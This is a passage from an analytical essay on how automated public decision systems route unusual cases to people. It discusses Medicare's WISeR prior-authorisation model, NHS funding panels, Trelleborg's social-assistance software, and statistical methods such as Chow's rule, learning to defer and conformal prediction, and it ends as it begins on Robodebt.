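In each state, one private technology company handles the requests. A doctor sends the company the patient's records, and the company compares them with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets software approve, or "affirm", a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case before the company refuses one. A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and submit the claim. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, Medicare holds the payment while a clinician at the company reviews the records.

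An advantage of this design is that the software only needs to recognise cases it can safely approve. Everything else goes to a person by default, so the software doesn't have to identify novel cases. The design also guards more against wrong refusals, which may leave somebody in pain, than against wrong approvals, which cost Medicare money. If a novel case looks like an ordinary approval, nobody examines it and Medicare pays.

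About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would affirm every request until it had the full version. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports this from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. The plan made the reviews pointless for a while, but it complied with the clinician rule, which restricts only refusals.

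The reviewing clinician's task is to confirm that a request fails the coverage criteria. The clinician can use professional judgment about what the records show, but has no authority to pay for a treatment that the criteria exclude. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells companies to check first that the service, the doctor and the patient all fall within the scheme, and it lists "dismissal" as a type of decision separate from a refusal. CMS wrote the clinician rule for refusals, so a request that fails the first check because of a mistyped name may never reach a clinician.

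### What the companies earn

The main objection to WISeR concerns money. A company receives a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS first discounts the saving by the proportion of claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. Suppose that a service costs $10,000 on average, the discount is 3% (a figure from CMS's own illustration) and the company's share is 10%. The $10,000 and the 10% are invented. Each refusal that stands then earns the company

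$10,000 × 0.97 × 0.10 = $970

The company earns nothing for an approval, but a doubtful refusal with only a 30% chance of surviving later challenges still earns it $291 on average, before costs.

CMS has several rules to counter this. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss a resubmission with another clinician, and the company pays for all the extra work. The company gets only one payment however often it refuses the same request, and it loses that payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. These rules deter refusals that doctors will fight, but they do less to deter refusals that doctors and patients accept. CMS also reduces payments for poor accuracy and slow decisions, but EFF found in the released records that a low quality score cuts them by only 5 to 10%. In the example, the company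 would still earn at least $873.

The clinicians in WISeR work for or under companies with a stake in the outcome, unlike the German court that reviewed emergency borrowing. This makes their review a weaker safeguard than the same review by someone with nothing to gain, though it doesn't show that any particular clinician decides unfairly.

The change also took power from the regional contractors. They still formally approve or deny the claims, but they must follow the companies' determinations. For this reason, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in its review of the scheme's legal status, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), that decision-making authority had effectively moved to the companies.

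### WISeR's first year

The early results are poor, though CMS has published too little for a firm judgment. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved initially, rising to 84% after a physician's review. If software made the initial approvals, physicians went on to approve about 58% of the requests it had not passed (22 of every 38). Physician review therefore mattered a great deal, and the result suggests that the software was passing too few of the sound requests and leaving the others to wait for a physician.

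Healthcare Dive compares the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. The gap is hard to interpret, since CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, and even a fair reviewer would probably refuse more of them.

EFF reports that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Delay may have done as much harm as refusal. The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters CMS sent between January and March confronting four of the six contractors. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters. In April,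 hospitals in Washington state told their association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start, which is plausible because CMS announced the programme only six months before its launch. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

The delays show a gap in the design. The rule that only a clinician may refuse a request doesn't cover requests that nobody answers, but for a patient in pain, 83 days without an answer is much the same as a refusal. Treating unanswered requests as approved after the deadline would close the gap and give the companies a strong reason to answer in time.

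CMS is also introducing "gold cards", which exempt doctors from review if the companies affirm at least 90% of their requests. Whether a request is reviewed then depends on the doctor's record rather than on the case. This will save a lot of work, but a specialist who treats unusual patients will probably find it harder to reach 90% than a colleague who treats routine ones.

Congress may still end the WISeR trial. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding the trial. It continues for now under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. In June, members of the House asked CMS for approval rates, waiting times and appeal results. They complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

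### Exception panels in the English NHS

WISeR sends a case to a person unless the software approves it, whereas with an exception panel the rule applies unless somebody argues against it. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses such panels for treatments it doesn't normally fund. Its doctors apply a written policy without software, but an agency could attach the same kind of panel to an automated system.

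Integrated care boards, the local bodies that pay for most hospital care, publish policies on who may have which treatment. A policy might allow weight-loss surgery only above a certain body mass index. If a patient falls outside the policy, the treating clinician can submit an individual funding request. Staff first check that the request is complete and makes an arguable case. It then goes to a panel that typically includes doctors, a pharmacist and lay members. The panel asks whether the patient is clinically exceptional, whether the treatment is likely to work and whether it is a reasonable use of money. A patient whose request is refused can usually ask for a review of how the panel reached its decision, but the reviewers don't reconsider the medical question.

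To count as clinically exceptional, a patient must normally differ significantly from others with the same condition at the same stage and, because of that difference, be likely to benefit significantly more from the treatment. Being seriously ill isn't enough if the other patients are just as ill. Showing that the treatment would help isn't enough either, because it may help all of them, and the policy is already not to fund it for the group.

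This test is much narrower than a test for novel cases, which need not be rare. A panel will usually turn away a patient who belongs to an identifiable group, on the grounds that the board should consider changing the policy for the whole group. This is reasonable because if the panel funded one member of a group of fifty, fairness would require it to fund the other forty-nine, and it would have rewritten the policy without the money or consultation that a new policy needs. But changing the policy can take many months, and the patient whose case exposed the gap may not have that long.

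The need for evidence makes the test even harder. Suppose a drug helps few patients in general, but a genetic marker seems to predict a good response. If one patient in ten has the marker, researchers can study them, but a patient who has it then belongs to a group and isn't exceptional. If one in 50,000 has it, the patient may well be exceptional, but there will be no trial to show that people with the marker benefit more. Panels can accept weaker evidence, such as a biological explanation or a good response to a similar drug, but they have to judge how much weaker it can be, and two panels may reasonably differ.

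The courts have corrected some versions of the test. In a 2008 case about a cancer drug, the High Court found fault with a West Sussex policy because it effectively required a patient to be unique. In 2011 the Court of Appeal upheld a North Staffordshire policy that excluded social factors. The patient had a body mass index of 43, below the local threshold of 50 for surgery, and wanted the panel to consider how obesity affected his private and family life. A serious defence of the exclusion, though it looks harsh, is that a panel that counted family life could end up preferring parents to childless people, or a patient who can tell a moving story to one who cannot.

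The clinician has to make the request and assemble the evidence, without extra time for it. A patient whose doctor is busy or doesn't know the process may never reach a panel. The ordinary policy then applies, and the patient goes without the treatment or pays for it. Panels also receive more requests when the rules tighten. In 2017 the *BMJ* reported that requests had risen by almost half in four years. They included common procedures such as hip and knee operations, so panels designed for rare exceptions had partly become the usual route to routine surgery.

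### A caseworker in reserve: Swedish social assistance

Swedish municipalities pay social assistance, a last-resort benefit for people whose other income doesn't cover their needs. One part of the benefit follows a national norm, and the other covers reasonable personal expenses. In Kaplow's terms, it combines a rule with a standard, which makes it harder to automate than child benefit.

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people, was the first municipality to automate these decisions. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, traced the application process there as it stood between 2017 and 2019. They interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers, studied internal reports and tried the online form.

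The applicant enters family members, income and expenses in a form, then books a meeting for the next day with an employment caseworker, where they agree on a plan of activities such as job applications. Software then takes over the clerical work. Its developers filmed a caseworker at a computer and programmed the same steps. The software logs in to the case system, copies the figures from the form and prepares them for checking against other agencies' records of benefits. It also checks that the applicant has an activity plan or, if unable to work, a certificate. It can then produce a positive, partly positive or negative decision.

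The municipality reported that software handled 85% of digital applications at least partly, including 30% that it handled entirely. About a quarter of applicants still used paper in 2017, so software probably handled closer to a fifth than a third of all applications without a caseworker. For most digital applications, software collected the information and did the calculations, while a person still had some part in the decision.

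Caseworkers handle complicated refusals and all appeals. Unlike WISeR, Trelleborg had no rule that only a person may refuse. The limit on automating refusals was practical. A manager explained that approvals were much easier to program, because there are many possible reasons for a refusal and the municipality has to justify each one. The manager also acknowledged that an applicant might get a partly negative decision that should have been positive.

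The face-to-face meeting could reveal unusual circumstances. An applicant might mention there that she is paying the rent of a brother in hospital, which she would never have typed into a form. But the employment caseworker is there to discuss work, and the staff who decide on the money normally deal with applicants only by post, telephone or the online platform. The brother's rent therefore affects the result only if the employment caseworker sees why it matters and passes it on. This may happen more often than the formal division of work suggests, since one manager described the meeting as part of the decision. One of the caseworkers who decide on the money welcomed the distance from applicants, because it allowed them to apply the rules without facing disappointed or angry people. That distance may well make decisions more consistent.

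The municipality also checked about one application in ten at random by asking for documents. These checks would catch a false figure for rent, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal a fact the form didn't cover. If nobody notices such a fact, the applicant receives the software's decision and has to appeal. Help desk staff print the decision and explain the reasons, but they don't write the appeal, partly because they don't want to be responsible if it fails.

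Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that staff thought automation supported their professional values and left more time for hard cases. The evidence is fairly thin, consisting of eleven interviews in Trelleborg and some with the national association of municipalities. The researchers spoke to no applicants and did not examine whether the decisions were fair or lawful. Trelleborg's own reports describe more people supporting themselves and lower spending on assistance, but the municipality introduced the employment meetings in 2015, two years before the software, so either change could explain the improvement.

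### Override, correction and appeal

There are three common ways to change a system's result. An official can override it, somebody can correct the inputs and rerun the system, or the claimant can appeal. Agencies sometimes describe all three as human oversight, although each gives people very different powers.

In an invented example, a care budget formula gives a disabled man £400 a week, less £90 if another adult lives in the household, on the assumption that this person will help him. The system awards him £310. In one version, he lives alone and an assessor ticked the wrong box. In another, he lives with his wife, but she is having chemotherapy and can't lift him for the next six months.

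Correction works well when someone has ticked the wrong box. The assessor changes the entry, the system recalculates and the award becomes £400. This takes no discretion, and the next person with the same facts will get the same amount. But correction doesn't help the man whose wife is ill. Every entry is true, so the system will produce £310 every time. An official could help him by recording that he lives alone. The man would then get the right amount for a false reason, and other agencies that use the record might later act on the false entry. An agency that allows only corrections therefore puts its most conscientious staff under some pressure to falsify records.

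With an override, the official can leave the true entry in place, set the award at £400 and record why. Only an override can account for a fact that has no field in the system. It is also the easiest power to misuse, because an official who can add £90 for a good reason can also add it for a friend, or deduct it from the award of someone they dislike. Agencies can limit the power by requiring written reasons, a second signature or a maximum change. They can also withdraw it, as Australia did with its aged-care funding tool. An override does little good if officials don't look at the cases. Where results take effect automatically, the man depends on an official happening to open his file, or on knowing whom to ring.

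The claimant has to start an appeal, and what it can achieve depends on the appeal body's powers. A body that checks only whether the agency applied the formula correctly will confirm the £310, because the agency did. A body that can reconsider the whole case might award £400, unless the law binds it to the same formula. If the appeal takes six months, the man goes without £90 a week for 26 weeks, or £2,340. He could use a back payment to settle a debt, but it would come too late to provide the help he needed while his wife was ill.

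WISeR combines correction and appeal. After a refusal, the doctor can correct the request by adding a missing scan or a better explanation, then resubmit it for a new decision. The refusal itself can't be formally appealed. To appeal, the doctor has to carry out the treatment, submit the claim and have Medicare deny it, so someone must risk the price of the treatment to find out whether the refusal was right.

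Medicare Advantage gives some idea of how many wrong refusals an appeal system can leave in place. In 2024 its insurers overturned 81% of the denials that people appealed, according to Undark (2026). But people appeal only about one denial in nine, so appeals reversed roughly 9% of all denials. The denials nobody appealed were probably sounder on average, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them were right. An agency also can't learn about errors in the claimant's favour from appeals, because nobody appeals against receiving too much.

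Many agencies use several of these designs at once. The table treats them separately and describes what each one does by itself.

| Design | Who notices an unusual case | Who decides it | Who has to ask | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral before the decision (German income tax) | A risk filter, random selection, an official or the taxpayer | A tax official | The taxpayer, in a free-text field, if the other checks miss the case | The computer's assessment stands unless the taxpayer objects within a month |
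| System may grant, only a person may refuse (WISeR) | The software, by failing to approve the request | A clinician at the company, within the coverage criteria | The doctor, who supplies the records and resubmits | Medicare pays |
| Exception panel (English NHS) | The treating clinician | The panel | The clinician, who must show that the patient is exceptional | The ordinary policy applies, and the patient goes without or pays |
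| Caseworker in reserve (Trelleborg) | The software, if it cannot settle the case, or a caseworker at the meeting | A social assistance caseworker | The applicant, by raising the fact or appealing | The software's decision takes effect |
| Override | An official who looks at the result | The same official, sometimes with a second signature | Nobody if officials look at every case, otherwise the claimant | The system's result takes effect |
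| Correction and rerun | Anyone who spots a wrong entry | The system, using the new entry | Whoever has the evidence | The wrong entry produces a wrong amount |
| Appeal | The claimant | A reviewing official or a tribunal | The claimant, often while going without the money | The decision becomes final |

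## How can a system tell that a case is novel?

Software has no direct test for novelty, because a designer who had thought of the relevant fact would usually have written it into the rule. Systems that send novel cases to an official therefore rely on signs in the data that often accompany novelty, such as uncertainty about the answer or a record unlike earlier ones.

### Chow's rule

The oldest method rejects cases when the system is in doubt about the answer. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the best policy, which engineers now call Chow's rule, is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold. The basic form of the rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. An agency also has to account for mistakes by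 the official who decides the rejected cases, which adds one term to the calculation.

Let p be the probability that the system decides a case wrongly and h the probability that an official does. Let c be the cost of a review and L the loss from a wrong decision. Leaving the case with the system costs pL on average, and referring it costs c + hL. Referral is cheaper when

p > h + c/L

Suppose a review costs £200 and a wrong decision costs £5,000. If officials are wrong 5% of the time, the system should refer a case to them when its own chance of error is above 9%, which is the officials' 5% plus the cost of a review as a share of the cost of a wrong decision (4%). If officials are wrong 20% of the time, the threshold is 24%. A case the system has a 15% chance of getting wrong should therefore go to the more accurate officials but not to the less accurate ones. Higher stakes lower the threshold,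 so if a wrong decision costs £50,000, the more accurate officials should review every case with a chance of error above 5.4%.

The system doesn't need an exact value of p because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, all that matters is which side of the threshold p falls on. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 therefore lead to the same referral. The rule's weakness for novel cases is that an estimate on the wrong side leads to the wrong decision about referral.

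*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between ambiguity and novelty as reasons for rejecting a case. A case is ambiguous if the recorded facts don't settle the answer, for instance because half the past applicants with the same record qualified and half did not. A model can learn this from its data and report a high p. In the paper's sense, a case is novel if it is too unlike past cases for the model to have learned anything reliable about it. The model still produces a p, but that p may be badly wrong. For example, a model trained on commuters' travel claims might report a 2% chance of error for an islander whose ferry has just stopped running, because the distance and income on the form look ordinary.

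### Learning to defer

A single value of h also hides differences between cases, since an official may be excellent with rent disputes but poor with foreign pensions. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which developers train the referral rule on the person's errors as well as the model's. They proved that learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection when the person's loss is the same on every case.

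The researchers had no records of real officials' decisions, so they simulated a decision-maker with a second model that received one extra fact. On data about criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending, the simulated person was wrong 24% of the time and the first model 29%. In another test, the researchers flipped 30% of the simulated person's answers about younger defendants, which made that person less accurate overall than the model. The learned rule then deferred less often on young defendants, and the best combinations did better than either the model or the person alone. But the extra fact was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which partly reveals the outcome being predicted. Officials seldom have such a clear advantage, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a benefits office could expect.

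Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added a simple training method. The model has one output for each possible answer and another for "defer". On each past case, training pushes up the output for the correct answer and, if the expert was right, the output for "defer". Suppose there is an 80% chance that granting a claim is correct and a 90% chance that the expert is right. The ideal outputs are then 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 for granting, 0.2/1.9 = 0.11 for refusing and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for deferring. The case goes to the expert because "defer" has the largest output. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

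The guarantee assumes that future cases and expert decisions follow the same pattern as the training data, but officials get tired and new ones replace them. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, dealt with this by feeding the expert's recent record into the referral rule, which improved decisions in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. Their method requires fairly prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, while a benefits agency may wait months for an appeal. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a more realistic arrangement in which experts are busy and their feedback arrives late and only for selected cases. An agency in that position learns little about the cases it never refers.

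The cases can change too. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned referral methods with five that refer a case when a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. The study used 101,442 photographs of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned method had learned to refer mainly the images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. When visual noise was added, that method tended to refer images the model classified correctly and keep those it got wrong. Some of the uncertainty thresholds performed better. On photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, however, no model classified well enough for a useful comparison. The study covered one dataset and only two learned methods, but it suggests that a referral rule can fail at the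 same time as the model it is supposed to check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model predicts weekly care budgets. The agency sets aside 999 past cases with known correct amounts that the developers did not use for training, and ranks the model's errors on them. If the 900th smallest error is £60, the system puts a margin of £60 on either side of every new prediction. The error on a new case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 errors, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin.

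More refined versions give hard cases a wider margin or, when the decision is between categories, list every plausible answer. An agency can then refer a case to a person if the margin is too wide or the list has more than one entry.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If 5% of cases are novel, the margins could miss the correct amount in every one of them and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the system keeps, so the share of correct answers among those may be below 90%.

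The argument about the ranking works only if the new cases and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that even a change in the mix of familiar groups can make the argument fail. Suppose the margins are right for 95% of people who live alone and 70% of people in shared households. If four-fifths of applicants live alone, the margins are right for 90% of applicants overall. If a reform raises the share of applicants from shared households to half, that figure drops to 82.5%, even though neither group has changed.

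*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is no larger than a weighted sum of distances between the distributions of the old cases and the new one, so a mild change causes only a small loss. But an agency can't calculate the distance for a circumstance it has never recorded.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the pandemic to test what happens after an abrupt change. Lee trained models on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July and tested them on later ones. The target was 90% coverage on eight tasks. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for a changed population detected a change on all eight, so they didn't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. Models that relied heavily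 on a single feature tended to lose the most coverage, though one of them lost almost none. If benefit data behave similarly, such tests could show an agency that its claimants had changed but not which of its programmes to suspend.

### Detecting unfamiliar records

A novelty detector measures how much a new record differs from earlier ones and does not use the decision system's answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a version that runs as a separate filter before the decision system. An agency could add such a filter to old rule-based software without rewriting that software.

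Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the signals a model already produces can't reliably identify novel cases. A model trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane has one of those features, the model may confidently classify it as a dog. In one test, they trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect dogs as novel. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random novel case a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, was 53.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, because the training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats. A model trained to separate eligible from ineligible claimants may similarly ignore whatever makes a new kind of claimant different.

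Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested 17 detectors on 14 data tables, the same format as benefit records. In each table they hid one category of case from the model and checked whether the detector flagged it when it appeared. The best detector, their own, had an average AUROC of 81.8%. When they set it to catch 95% of the hidden category, it also flagged about half of the ordinary cases.

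Much of the difficulty came from new people and organisations. On a table of recorded gestures, one model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar gestures by people already in its data and 0.51 for familiar gestures by new people. Its confidence was 0.76 for a gesture missing from its data, so an ordinary case from a newcomer looked stranger than a new kind of case. In a benefits agency, a detector with this problem would refer first-time applicants to staff and pass unusual claims from previous applicants. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by repeatedly removing a group of people from the model's data and scoring their records as if they were newcomers, which gave the detector examples of ordinary newcomers.

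Their work also gives a reason to doubt suppliers' accuracy figures. Developers often test a detector on randomly selected records, so the same people appear in both the training data and the test data. On six of the tables, this raised the scores of eight detectors by 5 to 16 points.

Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar records would refer some routine cases to people, such as a claim for triplets, and let some novel ones through. For example, the uneven earnings behind Robodebt's false debts were so common that a distance measure would probably have classed them as normal.

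### Checks for rule-based systems

Rule-based software does not attach a probability to its results. It returns the same £310 a week for a disabled man whether his wife is healthy or having chemotherapy, and nothing in the result marks the second case as unusual. Designers therefore have to add separate checks for novel cases.

The simplest checks look for missing or contradictory entries, such as a rent that exceeds the claimant's income when the form shows no savings. Others compare a record with the previous one. The German income tax filter flags large changes from the previous year and items that a taxpayer declares for the first time, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz. These are sensible signs that somebody's life has changed, but they will not catch a circumstance that the rule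 has handled badly for ten years. Officials are normally supposed to deal only with the flagged items, so they may miss an oddity elsewhere in the same return.

Comparisons also need accurate and consistent data. In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, the tax offices had not recorded the taxpayer's information correctly. Staff often entered it under the wrong code and sometimes used different codes for the same thing in successive years, which made comparison impossible.

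A designer who knows where a rule stops working can program the system to refer cases to a person at that point. In Baden-Württemberg, the automatic check covered up to seven rental properties per taxpayer. This limit is easy to apply because software can count properties reliably. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found clearly more errors in returns with eight or more properties, which officials had to handle without the check. The auditors took this as evidence that the check works. They may be right, but people with eight or more properties probably also file more difficult returns.

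Officials can also give the system their own knowledge of a taxpayer. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) explains that officials sort taxpayers into three risk classes because a machine can't make a safe assessment from the electronic data alone. The class affects how closely the office checks the next return. However, Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, found serious defects in the risk classes and advised tax offices not to use them until someone had established whether they were worth their cost, according to its *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025).

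All these checks depend on a designer or an official having suspected something. Claimants can flag their own cases even when neither has, for example in the German free-text field, but somebody has to read what they write.

### Language models and free text

Unusual facts also turn up in caseworkers' notes. Practitioners interviewed for *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) said that a useful note records, among other things, obstacles the client faces, such as a missing document, a lack of transport or a legal problem. They also said that real notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and local wording. A keyword search would miss much of this. Language models handle such writing far better, so they are an obvious tool for finding facts that the form omits.

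Recent systems use language models cautiously. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for organisations that support people with mental health problems. The assistant uses a language model to pick out facts such as age, income and savings, then applies formulas that people wrote from official guidance to assess whether the person is likely to qualify for a benefit. The developers chose this design because the model's direct answers about eligibility could be outdated or wrong. *CLAIRE* (2026), a system for filling in healthcare forms, is meant to enter only values that the source documents support and to stop when evidence is missing.

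Both designs make errors easier to trace, but they look for facts that already have a field. If a note says "wife started chemo, can't lift him", a system that extracts age, income and savings will miss it. For novel cases, a better design would have the model list every stated fact that no field covers and that might matter to the purpose of the payment. An official could read the list, with the original words beside it, in a minute or two. The model would make no decisions, and a false alarm would take little of the official's time. There seems to be little evidence on how well models do this task.

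The model may detect some people's problems more readily than others'. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models' factual answers can vary with the identity that a user's writing suggests. It used 100 questions about government benefits to test whether this identity made models more or less likely to tell users that they qualified. If referrals varied too, two claimants with the same problem could get different treatment because one of them writes in dialect. Before adopting the system, an agency can check for this by rewriting the same claims in several styles and comparing the referrals.

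### Facts that nobody recorded

Free text helps only if somebody has written the relevant fact down. A referral rule can use only the information the system holds about a case, including any text. If two cases have identical records but differ in a fact missing from the system, the rule gives both the same chance of referral.

Suppose 1,000 disabled applicants who live with another adult have identical records, but in 20 of these households the other adult is too ill to help. The software cannot tell which 20, and neither could a more powerful model of the same data. With the losses from the earlier example of perfect sorting, referring a group is worthwhile only if more than about 11% of its cases are novel. Here the share is 2%, so a system that estimated every probability correctly and followed the logic of Chow's rule would refer none of the 1,000 and leave all 20 people with the wrong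 amount.

Learning to defer only partly solves this problem. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts who have information that the model lacks, and they say it is hard to decide when to defer without seeing that information. A system can learn that officials do better on, say, applicants who have just left hospital, and refer that whole group. It still can't tell which of those applicants the unusual fact applies to.

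So a person has to supply z. The claimant can volunteer it, or an official can ask. The agency can also add a question to the form, such as "Can the other adult help with your care?" Once the formula uses the answer, the 20 cases become routine. But the agency has to find some of those cases before it knows to add the question.

### What an imperfect detector is worth

The earlier example assumed that the agency sorted every case correctly. Suppose instead that its detector catches 70% of novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones, and that 5% of its 100,000 cases are novel. These figures are invented, and the losses are the same as before.

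| Type of case | Number | Who decides | Loss per case | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, not flagged | 90,250 | Rule | 9 | 812,250 |
| Routine, wrongly flagged | 4,750 | Official | 52 | 247,000 |
| Novel, caught | 3,500 | Official | 52 | 182,000 |
| Novel, missed | 1,500 | Rule | 400 | 600,000 |
| All cases | 100,000 | | 18.4 on average | 1,841,250 |

The detector refers 8,250 cases, and more than half of them are routine. The average loss rises from 11.15 with perfect sorting to about 18.4, which is well below the 28.55 of the rule alone. The 1,500 missed cases account for 5.2 of the increase, and the 4,750 false alarms account for 2.0.

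Making the detector more sensitive could leave the agency worse off. Suppose it performed like the best detector in the tests by Wu and colleagues, catching 95% of the novel cases while flagging half of the routine ones. The agency would refer 52,250 cases, and the average loss would be about 32.4, higher than with no detector. In this example, officials are less accurate than the rule on routine cases, so sending them 47,500 routine cases adds more loss than catching the extra novel cases removes. This figure excludes the cost of the reviews. The result would be different if officials were as accurate as the rule on routine cases, so an agency can't choose a sensible setting for its detector without also measuring its officials' accuracy.

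### Random review of automated decisions

An agency doesn't know what share of novel cases its detector catches. Officials see the false alarms because the detector sends them those cases, but nobody reviews the novel cases it misses. To estimate their number, the agency can have people review a random sample of the cases that the detector didn't flag.

Lawyers use the same method when software searches millions of documents for evidence. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the software discarded and use the share that is relevant to estimate how many relevant documents it missed. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, calls this an elusion test in *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*.

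In the example, the system decides 91,750 cases by itself, and 1,500 of them, or 1.6%, are novel. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 16. The agency would estimate that the detector had missed 1,468 novel cases (16/1,000 × 91,750), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 840 to 2,370. Together with the 3,500 novel cases that officials had already received, this puts the detector's catch rate between 60% and 81%. That range is narrow enough to show that the detector needs work, but too wide to show whether a small change has improved it.

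Detecting rare problems takes much larger samples. If reviewers find no novel cases among 1,000, the whole pile could still contain about 275. ACEDS also warns that sampling only the discarded items can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends sampling the items people have already reviewed too. For an agency, this means rechecking some of the referred cases. If 700 of the 3,500 cases labeled novel turn out to be routine, the estimated catch rate falls from 70% to 66%.

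The method also depends on careful reviewers. German tax offices fully examine a random sample of returns, partly to test the filter. Rhineland-Palatinate set the sample at 3% of returns and later cut it to 2%. The state's audit office, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, rechecked 488 of these assessments and found defects in 60%, including failures to investigate and wrong amounts of tax. Taxpayers no longer send in most of their receipts, so a full examination should often involve asking for some, but officials had made inquiries in only one case in five. They had examined the random cases no more thoroughly than the ones with a few flagged items. The state tax authority replied that most of the cases predated a round of training and that results were already improving.

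This matters beyond the individual returns, because the groups that adjust the filter nationwide rely mainly on data from the random cases. Careless review makes a detector look better than it is. If reviewers in the invented example recognised only one in five of the novel cases in their sample, they would report about three. The agency would conclude that the detector had missed around 300 cases and caught 92%, when it had caught 70%. Reviewers who read only the recorded fields will also miss any fact the form left out, so at least some of them need to telephone the claimant or ask for documents.

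Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, had raised similar concerns. It reported that the finance ministry decided against special quality teams, arguing that no evidence from other states showed they helped. The ORH replied that there could hardly be any evidence, since only one state had such teams. The ministry turned to training instead, and by June 2025 the ORH considered its concerns largely met, although its follow-up contains no new error rate. An agency could test its reviewers directly by adding cases it already knows to be unusual to their sample, without telling them, and counting how many of the unusual facts they find.

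## Where have automated public decision systems failed?

Few agencies publish how often their automated systems are wrong, so most public knowledge of failures comes from inquiries, audits and lawsuits. The failures they describe are of four kinds:

- The rule was wrong or unlawful for most of the people it affected.
- The rule was reasonable but gave wrong results in unusual cases.
- The code or the data contained an error, so the software didn't apply the rule its designers intended.
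- A person was supposed to check the results, but the check existed only on paper.

Some systems failed in several of these ways at once. A route for novel cases is a remedy for only some of them.

### Robodebt's unlawful averages

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight. Robodebt used averages of annual income instead, which produced the false debts described earlier. An expert who reported to the royal commission into the scheme wrote in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

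Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches between benefit and tax records each year, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

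The new process began with a letter that asked the recipient to check their income online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the mismatch or agreed with the annual figure, the software averaged that figure across fortnights. It then calculated a debt for the fortnights in which the average was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10% penalty. People who truthfully confirmed their annual total weren't warned that the software would average it.

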